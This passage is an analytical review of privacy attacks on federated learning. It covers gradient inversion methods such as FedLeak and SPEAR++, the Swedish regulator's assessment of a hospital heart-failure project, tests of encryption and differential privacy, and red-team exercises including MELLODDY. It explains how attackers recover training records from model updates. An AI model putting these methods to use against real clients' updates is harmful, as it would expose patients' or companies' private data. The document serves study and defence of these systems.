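The YOLOv8-nano result also shows that a test can easily miss a leak. The mismatch changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path. With ordinary single-precision arithmetic, the attack produced a blank image. The researchers saw the leak only after switching to double precision.

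A good result on the direction test doesn't mean the attack will work. On small photographs, random steps won only 1% of the time for ConvNeXt-T and 9% for ViT-B/16, two modern image classifiers, yet neither model leaked. When the researchers started the search from a noisy copy of the true image, the final picture for these two models was only as good as that copy. They suggest that many different images match the gradient about equally well.

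### Modern classifiers and the effect of architecture

Valadi and colleagues also attacked five recent classifiers at ImageNet's usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. The client again trained on one image with known labels, and the attacker estimated the normalisation statistics from other data.

| Model | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
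| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Traces of the overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Traces of the overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

Swin-T was the only model on which the attack partly succeeded. When the client added a second image, the score fell to 0.108 and the picture became almost entirely noise. Its successor, SwinV2-T, normalises values after its main operations instead of before them. The two ResNets differ in a similar way, but SwinV2-T also has other changes, so the order of normalisation may not be the cause.

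The researchers attacked each model 30 times using the same single photograph, which they chose from five candidates because it was the easiest to reconstruct from Swin-T. A different photograph might have leaked more from one of the other models. The direction test couldn't show whether it would have, because at this resolution the random steps were too weak to succeed against any model.

Changing a model's architecture can also make it vulnerable. SwinV2-T leaked badly only after the researchers adapted its first layers to small images. Du and colleagues found that other design choices matter too, such as skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer. These help deep networks learn, but they also help attackers. Removing any one of them from a ResNet made the reconstructed images much worse.

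Another result from Du and colleagues suggests that standard attacks do not use the gradient well. On GoogLeNet, an older image network, they matched only the gradient from one block, which held 2.3% of the parameters. The LPIPS score improved to 0.088, from 0.205 with the full gradient. Some earlier attacks may therefore have failed because their search method was poor.

### Reconstructing images from larger batches

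In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) build their attack, FedLeak, on this idea. They argue that older searches stop well before matching the gradient. On a small network, an older attack ended with a gradient mismatch of 0.15 to 0.2. Even a visibly noisy copy of the true image had a mismatch below 0.1, so the search had not come close to a match.

FedLeak makes two main changes. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, which vary most as the image changes. In one test, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 15.1 to 21.3 decibels. It also checks the slope at a second, nearby point before each move and blends the two slopes. In the paper's example, the search minimises $x^2$ from $x = 0.5$ with a step size of 1. The slope there is 1, so an ordinary search alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. If 30% of the slope comes from −0.5,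 where it is −1, the blended slope is 0.4 and the search moves to 0.1.

Fan and colleagues reviewed medical studies and federated learning software to choose realistic settings. They simulated 100 clients with batches of 16 to 64 images and up to 12 local steps. The server had to infer the labels and had no access to batch statistics or similar images. Most tests used ResNet10, a small pre-trained network.

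With one local step and 64 images per batch, the attack scored 19.0 decibels on ImageNet photographs, 22.2 on images of skin lesions, and 16.1 on microscope images of lung and colon tissue. The tissue images were the hardest, so the researchers used them to test more local steps, with a new batch of 16 images at each step:

| Local steps | FedLeak | Older attack that also uses a generative image model |
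|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 dB | 11.3 dB |
| 4 | 15.6 dB | 10.9 dB |
| 12 | 13.6 dB | 10.4 dB |

Twelve steps correspond to one pass over a client's 200 images. On Fan and colleagues' scale, only a small portion of the data is recognisable at this level. Three volunteers compared the reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4% had strongly similar content, against 0.35% for the older attack. Tissue images of the same type can look alike, so similar content doesn't mean anyone could identify a patient. Even so, the attack clearly recovered something in settings where earlier attacks had failed.

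FedLeak still needs to see one client's update. Combining two clients' updates weakened it considerably, and combining three stopped it.

### Exact recovery from fully connected layers

*SPEAR++* (2025) avoids the search for a matching image. It applies to a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, and recovers the layer's inputs almost perfectly from an honest client's update. The gradient of such a layer is

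$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = S X^\top,$$

where each column of $X$ is one record and the matching column of $S$ contains that record's error signal at every unit. The attacker can easily split the gradient into two matrices, but there are infinitely many ways to do so, and most of them mix the records together.

The attacker can identify the right solution because ReLU switches each unit off for about half of the records, so about half of the numbers in $S$ are zero. Suppose two records have the error signals (3, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 4, 0), but the attacker's first attempt produces their sum, (3, 1, 6, 0), and their difference, (3, −1, −2, 0). Adding these gives (6, 0, 4, 0), and subtracting them gives (0, 2, 8, 0). Each result has more zeros than the mixtures and is twice one of the original signals. The attacker looks for combinations with many zeros, uses the bias gradients to correct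 the scale, and then solves for the records.

An earlier version, SPEAR, found these combinations by random guessing, which became far too slow for batches of about 24 images. The new version uses a guided search. On small photographs and a network with 4,000 units in each hidden layer, it recovered every tested batch of 100 or 150 images. With 210 images, it recovered 7% or 77% of batches, depending on the search algorithm. Narrower networks leak less. With 1,000 units per layer, the new version recovered every batch of 65 images but no batch of 150.

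Several local steps did not stop this attack. In one test, each client had 150 images and trained in batches of 30 for 15 passes, or 75 steps. The attack recovered 92% of these clients' data by a standard that allowed small errors. It also worked despite light noise.

The attack's main restriction is that it recovers the original data only if the model's first layer is fully connected, and most image networks start with convolutions. From a deeper layer, it recovers only the network's internal features. The number of records also can't exceed the number of inputs or units in the layer. The attack is therefore a small threat to standard image models, but it could matter for tables of patient data, which often go straight into a fully connected layer.

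### Why the studies disagree

All the studies of gradient-matching attacks on images found that larger batches and more local steps on new images weaken them. Their conclusions differ partly because they define success differently. Fan and colleagues' tissue reconstructions had an average LPIPS of 0.34, which Du and colleagues would count as a clear failure. Even when the average reconstruction is unrecognisable, one in five can still show content similar to the original image.

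The attacks also differ. Valadi and colleagues matched the whole gradient, with optional weights for different layers, and argue that the gradient itself lacks the missing information. Their direction test supports this only for the mismatch they measured. Matching the largest half of the gradient might give the search a clearer direction. Valadi and colleagues did not test or discuss FedLeak, and Fan and colleagues did not attack any object detectors, so nobody knows whether FedLeak would succeed where the older attacks failed.

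Fan and colleagues overstate how much information the gradient contains. They argue that only one batch should produce a given gradient, because the gradient has far more numbers than the batch has pixels. This size difference holds in their example of 64 handwritten digits, which have about 50,000 pixels against the network's 4.9 million parameters. But 64 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels contain 9.6 million values, about twice the number of parameters in the same network. Du and colleagues prove that in such cases at least one other batch produces the same gradient. FedLeak can still find a likeness, probably because it favours smooth, natural-looking images, but the details aren't guaranteed to be right.

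The choice of models probably explains much of the remaining gap. Valadi and colleagues say their conclusions should not be extended to common medical-imaging set-ups, whose small convolutional networks and low resolutions resemble the designs that leaked in their tests. Fan and colleagues used ResNet10, a small convolutional network, and two of their three harder datasets are medical. Their clients also used a low learning rate of 0.0001, so the model barely changed between steps and the update stayed close to a sum of gradients. The clients' normalisation mode could also matter, but Fan and colleagues do not specify it.

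*SPEAR++* shows that large batches and many local steps are not enough to protect every model. This doesn't contradict the negative results on modern image models, because *SPEAR++* attacks a different kind of network.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack does not prove that an update is safe, because a stronger attack may succeed later. FedLeak, for example, succeeded on batches where older attacks had failed.

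The negative results also provide little evidence about attackers with more knowledge, because Valadi and colleagues exclude image models trained on data similar to the client's. They acknowledge that GradViT (2022), an attack that uses a pre-trained network to guide its search, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers. GradViT's developers found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but ViT-B/16 was the most resistant model in Valadi and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

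Most of these tests also exclude malicious servers. Wang and colleagues tested one attack by such a server, which changes the model's final layer to magnify the gradients of one class of image. On a pre-trained ResNet-18, the attack clearly recovered one image from a batch of 128, provided no other image in the batch belonged to the same class. It failed completely on a vision transformer.

Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in how real the threat is. Five of the seven researchers on the study by Valadi and colleagues work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software. Hatamizadeh and colleagues all worked at NVIDIA, which develops a federated learning toolkit. University researchers, including Du and Wang, reached similar conclusions. Valadi and colleagues have also published their attack code, so others can check their results.

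Negative results for images don't carry over to other data. Attacks on text, for example, have recovered whole batches exactly. Valadi and colleagues cite a Swedish hospital project as a reason for their study, but that project used tables of patient data. They leave open whether their findings apply to such data.

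## The Swedish hospital project and the regulator's assessment

In the Swedish project that Valadi and colleagues cite, two public healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, planned to train a model without exchanging patient records. The model would predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days of their last stay. In 2022 the providers took the plan to Sweden's privacy regulator, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY). In March 2023, IMY concluded that exchanging models could itself disclose patients' data.

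The plan was the subject of IMY's first "regulatory sandbox", in which the regulator advises one project in a series of workshops and then publishes its reasoning. The providers tested the technical set-up, but IMY's *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023) confirms that they used no real personal data, so the pilot could not have exposed any patient.

### The plan and IMY's three answers

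IMY's full Swedish report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a standard federated set-up with two clients and a central server. The providers would agree on the model's design, the number of local passes, and variables such as sex, age and length of stay. In each round, each provider would send all its weights to the server.

IMY and the providers, supported by the national AI centre AI Sweden, chose three legal questions:

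| Question | IMY's answer | What IMY left open |
|---|---|---|
| May each provider train on its own patients' data? | It appears so. The law allows providers to use patient data to improve care, and IMY reads this as covering new technology. | Whether the plan used more data than necessary |
| Would joint training disclose personal data between the providers? | Yes, in this case, because one provider could extract the other's data. | Whether other forms of federated learning would too |
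| Is there a legal basis for that disclosure? | Possibly, if the data is not secret, but patient data generally is. | Whether any exception to secrecy applies |

The second answer removed the plan's main legal advantage. The providers had chosen federated learning to avoid disclosing patient data, and now they needed a legal basis for disclosing it. However, IMY was giving guidance and did not prohibit the project.

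IMY also stated its conclusion more confidently in its *English Summary* than in its detailed Swedish assessment. According to the summary, extraction is "possible, albeit cumbersome", and the providers "would be disclosing personal data". In the Swedish assessment, IMY concludes only that disclosure cannot be ruled out.

IMY did not settle who would be legally responsible for the central server. In January 2023, slides by its chief of staff still listed the legal basis for central processing as one of the three questions (Lönnheden, 2023). The final report replaced this with a question about disclosure between the providers.

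### The attacks behind the assessment

IMY considered two attacks. Both require the trained shared model and the attacker's own patient data, which each provider would have.

The first, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Every patient in this data had heart failure, so a match would reveal a diagnosis. IMY describes the attack as follows:

1. The attacker enters its own patients' records and some invented ones into the shared model, and notes the predicted risks.
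2. It trains a second model to tell from those predictions which records the shared model was trained on.
3. It applies the second model to other plausible records.
4. It removes its own patients from the matches. With only two providers, any remaining matches probably belong to the other one.

The attack requires the two providers to have similar patients. It also tends to work better when a model is overfitted, meaning it fits its training data too closely. The providers planned to limit training to prevent overfitting. *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, a technical follow-up to IMY's report by Brännvall, Linge and Östman, notes that such attacks produce many false positives. It questions whether published successes would carry over to well-trained models.

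In the second attack, model inversion, the attacker tries to recreate a record. In IMY's description, the attacker starts with a random record, changes its values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, and concludes that the resulting record was probably in the training data. This doesn't follow, because if the model has learned that age and long stays increase the risk, the attacker might end up with a 95-year-old who stayed for 60 days, whether or not such a patient exists. Brännvall and colleagues describe a more credible version, in which the attacker already knows some facts about a person and uses the model to infer a missing one.

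IMY's evidence for the risk came from the providers. They estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge of federated learning, deliberate intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might then succeed. IMY cites no experiment or attack paper, and does not report that anyone attacked the model.

Neither attack is gradient inversion, although Valadi and colleagues describe IMY's concern that way. IMY warns that a provider's weights could carry personal data to the server, but it doesn't describe how anyone could extract that data. Brännvall and colleagues noticed this gap and recommended also considering leaks from updates. The image tests by Valadi and colleagues don't settle whether IMY was right about tabular data.

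IMY did not discuss an attack that may be easier than model inversion. With only two participants, either provider could subtract its own contribution from a plain average and obtain the other's locally trained model after every round, which reveals more than the shared model alone. Nobody has published a test of this attack on the hospitals' design, and many local training passes might make records hard to recover. But because of this attack, IMY's conclusion could be right even though its account of model inversion is unconvincing.

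### Why the law does not require an actual attack

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified. Recital 26, which explains how to apply this definition, requires an organisation to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. Relevant factors include cost, time and the available technology.

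The test is what someone could realistically do, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for an attack. If the other provider could realistically identify patients from a set of weights, sending the weights discloses personal data even if that provider never tries. A regulator's conclusion that weights are personal data is therefore not evidence that anyone has extracted a record from them.

"Reasonably likely" is still a higher standard than "possible". IMY doesn't mention recital 26 in its reasoning on disclosure, and it seems to apply a lower standard when it concludes that disclosure cannot be ruled out. It could have argued that a large hospital like Sahlgrenska, which has its own AI competence centre, could easily spare a specialist for two weeks. However, the attack might fail, and it would require a deliberate breach by people with a legal duty of confidentiality. IMY reports the estimates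 of skill and time but does not weigh these arguments.

*En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), a report by the Swedish government inquiry Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, describes one practical version of the test. A "motivated intruder" with reasonable skills, but no special expertise in re-identification, tries to identify people using public sources, without committing a crime. If the intruder fails, the anonymisation is considered sufficient.

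The attacks on the hospitals' model might fall outside this test because they need specialist knowledge. But the test suits data released to the public better than a model shared between two hospitals. A hospital has the model itself and records of similar patients, which an ordinary intruder would not have.

### What happened to the project

Valadi and colleagues write that the project "was not extended" as a result of IMY's conclusion, but they give no source. The claim can't be checked against IMY's report, which came out before any decision based on it. The participants told IMY that the guidance was valuable and would help their continued work on AI in healthcare, though it gave no final answers.

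AI Sweden's project page, *Regulatory Pilot Testbed*, says the pilot began in autumn 2022 and IMY published the results in early 2023. The page mentions neither a continuation nor a decision to stop. The pilot may have ended as planned, since its purpose was to produce legal guidance.

The statement could still be correct. Johan Östman, one of its authors, worked at AI Sweden when he co-wrote the technical follow-up, and another author works there now, so they may know things that neither organisation has published. The unresolved secrecy problem would also have been a good reason not to continue. But the public evidence does not show that the providers abandoned the project because of IMY.

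Swedish healthcare organisations are still considering federated learning. In June 2026, AI Sweden's *Från fritext till patientsäkerhet* presented it as one way for health regions to train models on incident reports without pooling them. These reports contain free text, and attacks have recovered text word for word from some simulated updates.

### Tests of encryption and noise

Brännvall and colleagues, from AI Sweden and the research institute RISE, used public data to test two protections. They thanked staff from both providers for contributing.

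The first was homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each participant encrypts its update, other participants add the encrypted updates, and one participant decrypts only the total. The researchers simulated this with 2 to 16 participants and two models. One was a model with 10 parameters that predicted heart disease from patient records. The other was a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of skin lesions. They trained only its last layer, which has 3,591 parameters.

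With suitable settings, encryption barely affected accuracy. With two participants, accuracy on heart disease was 68.7% to 68.8% under the better of the two encryption schemes, against 68.8% without encryption. For the skin model, encrypting an update took 8 milliseconds and increased its size from 92 to 162 kilobytes. Training all 11.5 million parameters would have produced encrypted updates of almost 460 megabytes.

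This would stop a central server from reading either hospital's update. It could also help legally because, according to the inquiry, Swedish secrecy law does not treat data as revealed if encryption prevents the recipient from reading it. But it does not solve the problem IMY identified. Both hospitals would still receive the decrypted shared model, which IMY's two attacks use, and could work out each other's weights from it.

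The second protection, differential privacy, is more relevant to IMY's attacks because it covers the trained model. The researchers tested it separately from federated training and measured the share of correct predictions:

| Privacy loss ($\varepsilon$) | Heart-disease model | Skin-lesion model |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| 30 | 68.2% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 67.9% | 35.6% |
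| 0.1 | 67.3% | 19.2% |

Brännvall and colleagues call these results inconclusive because noise badly damaged the skin model. The results are more encouraging for the hospitals' plan. Like the hospitals' model, the heart-disease model makes a prediction from a short list of facts about each patient, and it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy even with very strong protection. But IMY doesn't give the size of the hospitals' model, and a larger one might lose more. The researchers measured only accuracy and cost, and did not test whether either protection would stop an attack.

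### Swedish and European positions since 2023

Valadi and colleagues also report that Swedish regulators have become more favourable to federated learning, but they cite the 2026 government inquiry, not IMY. The government set up that inquiry to promote privacy-enhancing technology, and had already argued in *Integritetsbevarande metoder för en mer datadriven och samverkande förvaltning* (2025) that such methods could support AI development.

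The inquiry is positive about federated learning but repeats IMY's 2023 warning that sharing a model can mean sharing personal data. It recommends combining federated learning with other protections and stresses that no technology gives a public body the right to share data. If the recipient can identify people or reconstruct their data, the sender needs a legal basis and must comply with secrecy law.

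IMY does not appear to have reversed its position. The inquiry cites a 2025 report in which IMY accepts privacy-enhancing technology as a possible safeguard, but that report concerns trusted hardware in connected vehicles. In later slides on generative AI, IMY still warns that a model can contain personal data learned in training, and says that data protection rules therefore normally need to be considered. IMY's next three sandbox projects covered sensors in a public square, AI for redacting documents, and information sharing between banks.

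The secrecy problem also remains. In December 2025, a new Swedish rule made it easier for public authorities to share secret information about individuals, but only for purposes such as preventing crime and incorrect payments, which do not include training a model to improve care.

Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, is the main European guidance on trained models. According to the inquiry, the Board says that an organisation must be able to show that its model is anonymous, meaning that nobody can extract personal data from it, and should consider testing how well the model resists attempts to identify people. Developers can therefore challenge a finding like IMY's with evidence from attacks on their own model.

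The opinion is about models, but its reasoning should also apply to the hospitals' updates, since each update was a complete set of trained weights. The European Union's 2025 *TechDispatch* on federated learning lists what clients exchange during training as a place where personal data may be found. Neither position implies that every update is personal data. That depends on what the update contains and what its recipient could do with it.

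In its 2026 draft guidelines on scientific research, the European Data Protection Board accepts privacy-enhancing technologies such as synthetic data and homomorphic encryption as possible safeguards. A safeguard reduces the risk of processing personal data but does not by itself make the data anonymous.

The inquiry found no general guidelines for testing resistance to re-identification. It warns that organisations unsure whether their data is anonymous may add more protection than they need or not share data at all. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (Brannvall, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) asks regulators to clarify when results from distributed health data count as anonymous. It assumes that a total across all hospitals can be safe to release even when one hospital's partial result is not, for example because that result covers only a few patients.

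## Tests on running systems and the record of incidents

Most researchers who have attacked updates simulated the updates on their own computers. Four exercises came closer to real deployments, but none recovered a real participant's data from a live update.

| Exercise | What the testers attacked | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gboard test, 2020 | The finished model | Real users' text, plus invented phrases |
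| UK-US prize challenges, 2022 to 2023 | Prototype systems as a whole | Synthetic |
| NIST genomics exercise, 2025 | Each client's trained model, through queries only | Soybean genes |
| MELLODDY drug-discovery project, 2022 | Combined updates and the finished shared layers | Public chemical data |

### Planted phrases in Gboard's live training

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether a Gboard model would memorise rare phrases. They wanted to protect users from anyone who had the finished model, and they assumed the server was trustworthy. Their results therefore don't show what a server could read in an update.

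Researchers made up 27 phrases of five random Spanish words each and put them on 189 simulated phones. Each phone held 200 sentences, of which 1, 14 or all 200 were copies of its phrase. The simulated phones then joined real users' phones in training Gboard's Spanish model for 2,000 rounds. Each simulated phone took part about 1,150 times, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone, which made memorisation more likely.

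The researchers then gave the model the first two words of each phrase and checked whether the correct ending was among its five likeliest completions. They planted three phrases for each combination of phones and copies:

| Phones with the phrase | 1 copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

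The researchers recovered seven phrases, each of which was on several phones. They never recovered a phrase that was on only one phone, even when that phone held nothing else and the model was trained on the phrase about 230,000 times. *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2020) had studied the same question in simulations.

The model may still have learned a trace of one single-phone phrase. The researchers also ranked each phrase's ending against two million random endings, and this phrase's ranked about 1,600th. If the model had learned nothing, the chance of at least one of the nine single-phone phrases ranking that high would be less than 1%.

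Differential privacy protects one person's data much better than it protects a phrase many people share. In the researchers' example, a guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$ for one person becomes an $\varepsilon$ of 16 and a $\delta$ of 0.53 for a group of 16, which is almost no protection. They made no formal privacy claim for this model, because the server could not confirm how many phones were eligible or that it was choosing among them at random. If the choice had been random among four million phones, their best estimate of the number eligible, $\varepsilon$ would have been about 5.4.

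Google's researchers ran the experiment only once, because training took three weeks, and they caution that a cleverer attack might extract more. They could also have used the same set-up to test gradient inversion. Google knew exactly what text was on the simulated phones, so it could have kept the phones' updates and tried to recover the text from them without putting any user at risk.

### Red-team competitions

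In 2022 and 2023, the British and American governments ran prize challenges for privacy-preserving federated learning. DrivenData, which hosted the competition, explains that "blue teams" built systems and "red teams" attacked them. According to the official announcement, *At Summit for Democracy the United Kingdom and the United States announce*, the red teams tried to reveal the original training data, and how well the systems resisted decided the final winners. The organisers wanted end-to-end protection, so the task was broader than inverting updates.

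The competition could not have exposed anyone's personal data. UKRI's *Privacy-enhancing technologies prize challenges* describes the health and mobility data in the pandemic track as records of a fictitious population. SoS-VO's *Winners Announced in First Phase of UK-US Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* confirms that the datasets contained no real client information.

The final ranking compares the designs but doesn't measure how much an attacker could recover from an ordinary federated system. The winning entries combined several protections, more than many deployments have. The red teams also had only a few months, whereas an operator that stores updates can wait years for a better attack.

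In 2025, NIST invited the public to attack models trained on genomic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that did best against two of the three versions of these models. Four clients had each trained a model to predict soybean seed colour from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker, a malicious server, could query the models and had one client's help. It had to decide which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records.

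Bertoli was right for 53.4% of the records when the clients used no differential privacy and 38.4% when $\varepsilon$ was 200. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, Bertoli's accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. However, in Bertoli's separate simulation of federated training, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 also cut the model's accuracy at predicting the colour from about 93% without noise to between 16% and 47%.

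Some records are at greater risk than these averages indicate. Bertoli also tested a simpler attack on one client's unprotected model. It identified 12 of the 13 training records and wrongly flagged at most one of 103 others. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) reports that earlier assessments of medical AI missed this kind of risk because they measured only the average across patients.

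In this exercise, the clients made 100 passes over small datasets, which helped the attacker by making the models more likely to memorise the records. But the attacker was limited to the models' predictions, while a real server in this position would normally receive the parameters too.

### The MELLODDY audit

MELLODDY was a three-year project in which ten pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models to predict the effects of chemical compounds. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that the companies trained on about 20 million compounds, most of them unpatented trade secrets. The compounds aren't personal data, but a company that found a rival's compound in the training data could learn what drugs the rival was working on.

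The MELLODDY project checked separately for break-ins and for leaks from the training method. For break-ins, it hired the security firm cirosec to review the code and try to penetrate the platform before each yearly run. Dieckmann and Göller's *IT security of the MELLODDY platform* describes two weeks of auditing, two weeks of repairs and a week of retesting. At least six of the ten companies then had to approve the run. The firm reported its findings confidentially, so outsiders know that the platform passed but not what the auditors found.

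In *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) attacked a small version of the system to study leaks from training. They divided a public database of compounds among ten simulated companies. The attacker started with a known compound and tried to find out whether anyone had trained on it.

The model describes each compound by a "fingerprint", a list of 32,000 chemical features that are either present or absent. A typical compound has fewer than 70 of them. If no compound in a batch has a certain feature, all the gradients for that feature's weights are zero. The gradients therefore reveal which features are present in the batch, just as an update from a word-list model reveals which words a user typed. For each feature of the target compound, the attacker checks whether more than half of that feature's weights have non-zero gradients. If every feature passes, the compound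 was probably in the batch.

The attack worked on the companies' combined update, so secure aggregation did not stop it. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It detected every compound that was present, but gave a false alarm in about 35% of the batches without the compound. If one in 100 tested compounds were in the batch, the attacker would get about 35 false alarms for every correct hit. An attack on the finished shared layers was right 62% of the time.

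Oldenhof and colleagues cite this study for a higher figure, an accuracy above 90% against a single company's update. They may mean the study's estimate of a 93% chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds. That estimate uses accuracy as the probability of success. By the same method, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of two attackers guessing by coin toss succeeds.

Pejó, Remeli and Ács write in *Privacy @ MELLODDY* that the project's main privacy goal was to prevent anyone from linking a compound to one company. Secure aggregation achieves this only while the same companies take part in every round. Pejo and colleagues simulated a company leaving halfway through training. The attack detected the company's compound in 26 of the 30 passes over the data before the company left and in none of the 30 afterwards, so the attacker could tell whose compound it was. Oldenhof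 and colleagues suggest contracts that allow companies to join or leave only in groups.

The central server could not run these attacks because the companies also added a shared mask that hid even the total from it, so the remaining risk came from the companies themselves. Ngo et al. (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that combining updates gives weak protection against membership inference even in a single round, because other clients' updates do little to hide an update that contains so many numbers.

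Pejo and colleagues also tried differential privacy, but the noise needed for an $\varepsilon$ of 7.3 made the model useless. Setting very small gradients to zero worked better. It made the attack on updates no better than guessing, without reducing the model's accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack works by finding features with non-zero gradients. A defence that creates zeros would defeat it, but an attacker who knew about the defence could adjust the test.

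The attack would probably have done worse against the real training runs. Oldenhof and colleagues report 50 or 80 batches per pass, which implies roughly 250,000 to 400,000 compounds in each combined update. That many compounds would include almost all of the 32,000 features, so nearly any compound would pass the test. Pejo and colleagues found that larger batches made the attack less accurate, but they did not test it on company data. A more sensitive attack might still work on batches that large.

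### The search for incidents

A news search on 6 December 2026 for breaches of federated learning systems and gradient inversion incidents found no confirmed case of anyone using an update to expose a real person's data. The closest match was a Russian news story about research, *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* ("80% of other people's texts could be read without access to the originals") (Antipov, 2026).

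This was a single search of news coverage. It did not include the AI Incident Database, the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, breach notices, decisions by courts and regulators, or vulnerability records for federated learning software. Any of these could contain a case that journalists missed.

Suliman and Leith attacked Gboard updates that they had simulated, and the Swedish hospital pilot that IMY assessed used no patient data, so these two well-known examples are not incidents either.

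### How much the lack of known incidents proves

Clients can't detect an operator that inverts their updates in private, so victims wouldn't know to complain. If private information did surface, the victim would probably suspect a hacked account before suspecting a keyboard model.

Even much larger thefts can go unnoticed for a long time. Masnick, Cushing and Bode report in *data breach* that hackers had a live feed of an identity-verification company's scans for over a year, and that they made 153 million driving-licence scans available on a website. Someone who inverted a few updates for their own use would leave much less for others to find.

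A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has exposed a participant's data by inverting an update. Let $d$ be the chance that, if this had happened, a search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that it happened anyway is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8}.$$

If $d$ is 90%, the failed search lowers the probability from 20% to 2.4%, so it is strong evidence. If $d$ is 5%, the probability falls only to 19.2%. The value of $d$ could easily be that low. For example, if someone notices one exposure in five, half of those become public, and the search finds half of the public ones, $d$ is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%.

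The lack of known cases is better evidence against widespread exposure than against a single case. If there had been 50 unrelated exposures, each with a 5% chance of being found by the search, the chance of finding at least one would be about 92%. But one operator secretly inverting thousands of updates might be no easier to discover than a single case, because the same secrecy would hide all of them.

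Outside attackers usually have easier ways to get data, which is also a reason to start with an estimate below 20%, at least for them. *Japan Sees Sharp Rise in Web Data Leaks Amid Mobile API Abuse* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Japan's cybersecurity response centre links recent leaks to known software flaws and abuse of the interfaces that mobile apps use to fetch data. An intruder who breaks into a phone or a hospital's database likewise gets the original records.

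This argument is weaker for an outside company that runs the server, or for a hospital that wants the records of another hospital in a joint project, because neither has legitimate access to the raw data. For them, inversion could be the easier way to get the data and the one least likely to be noticed.
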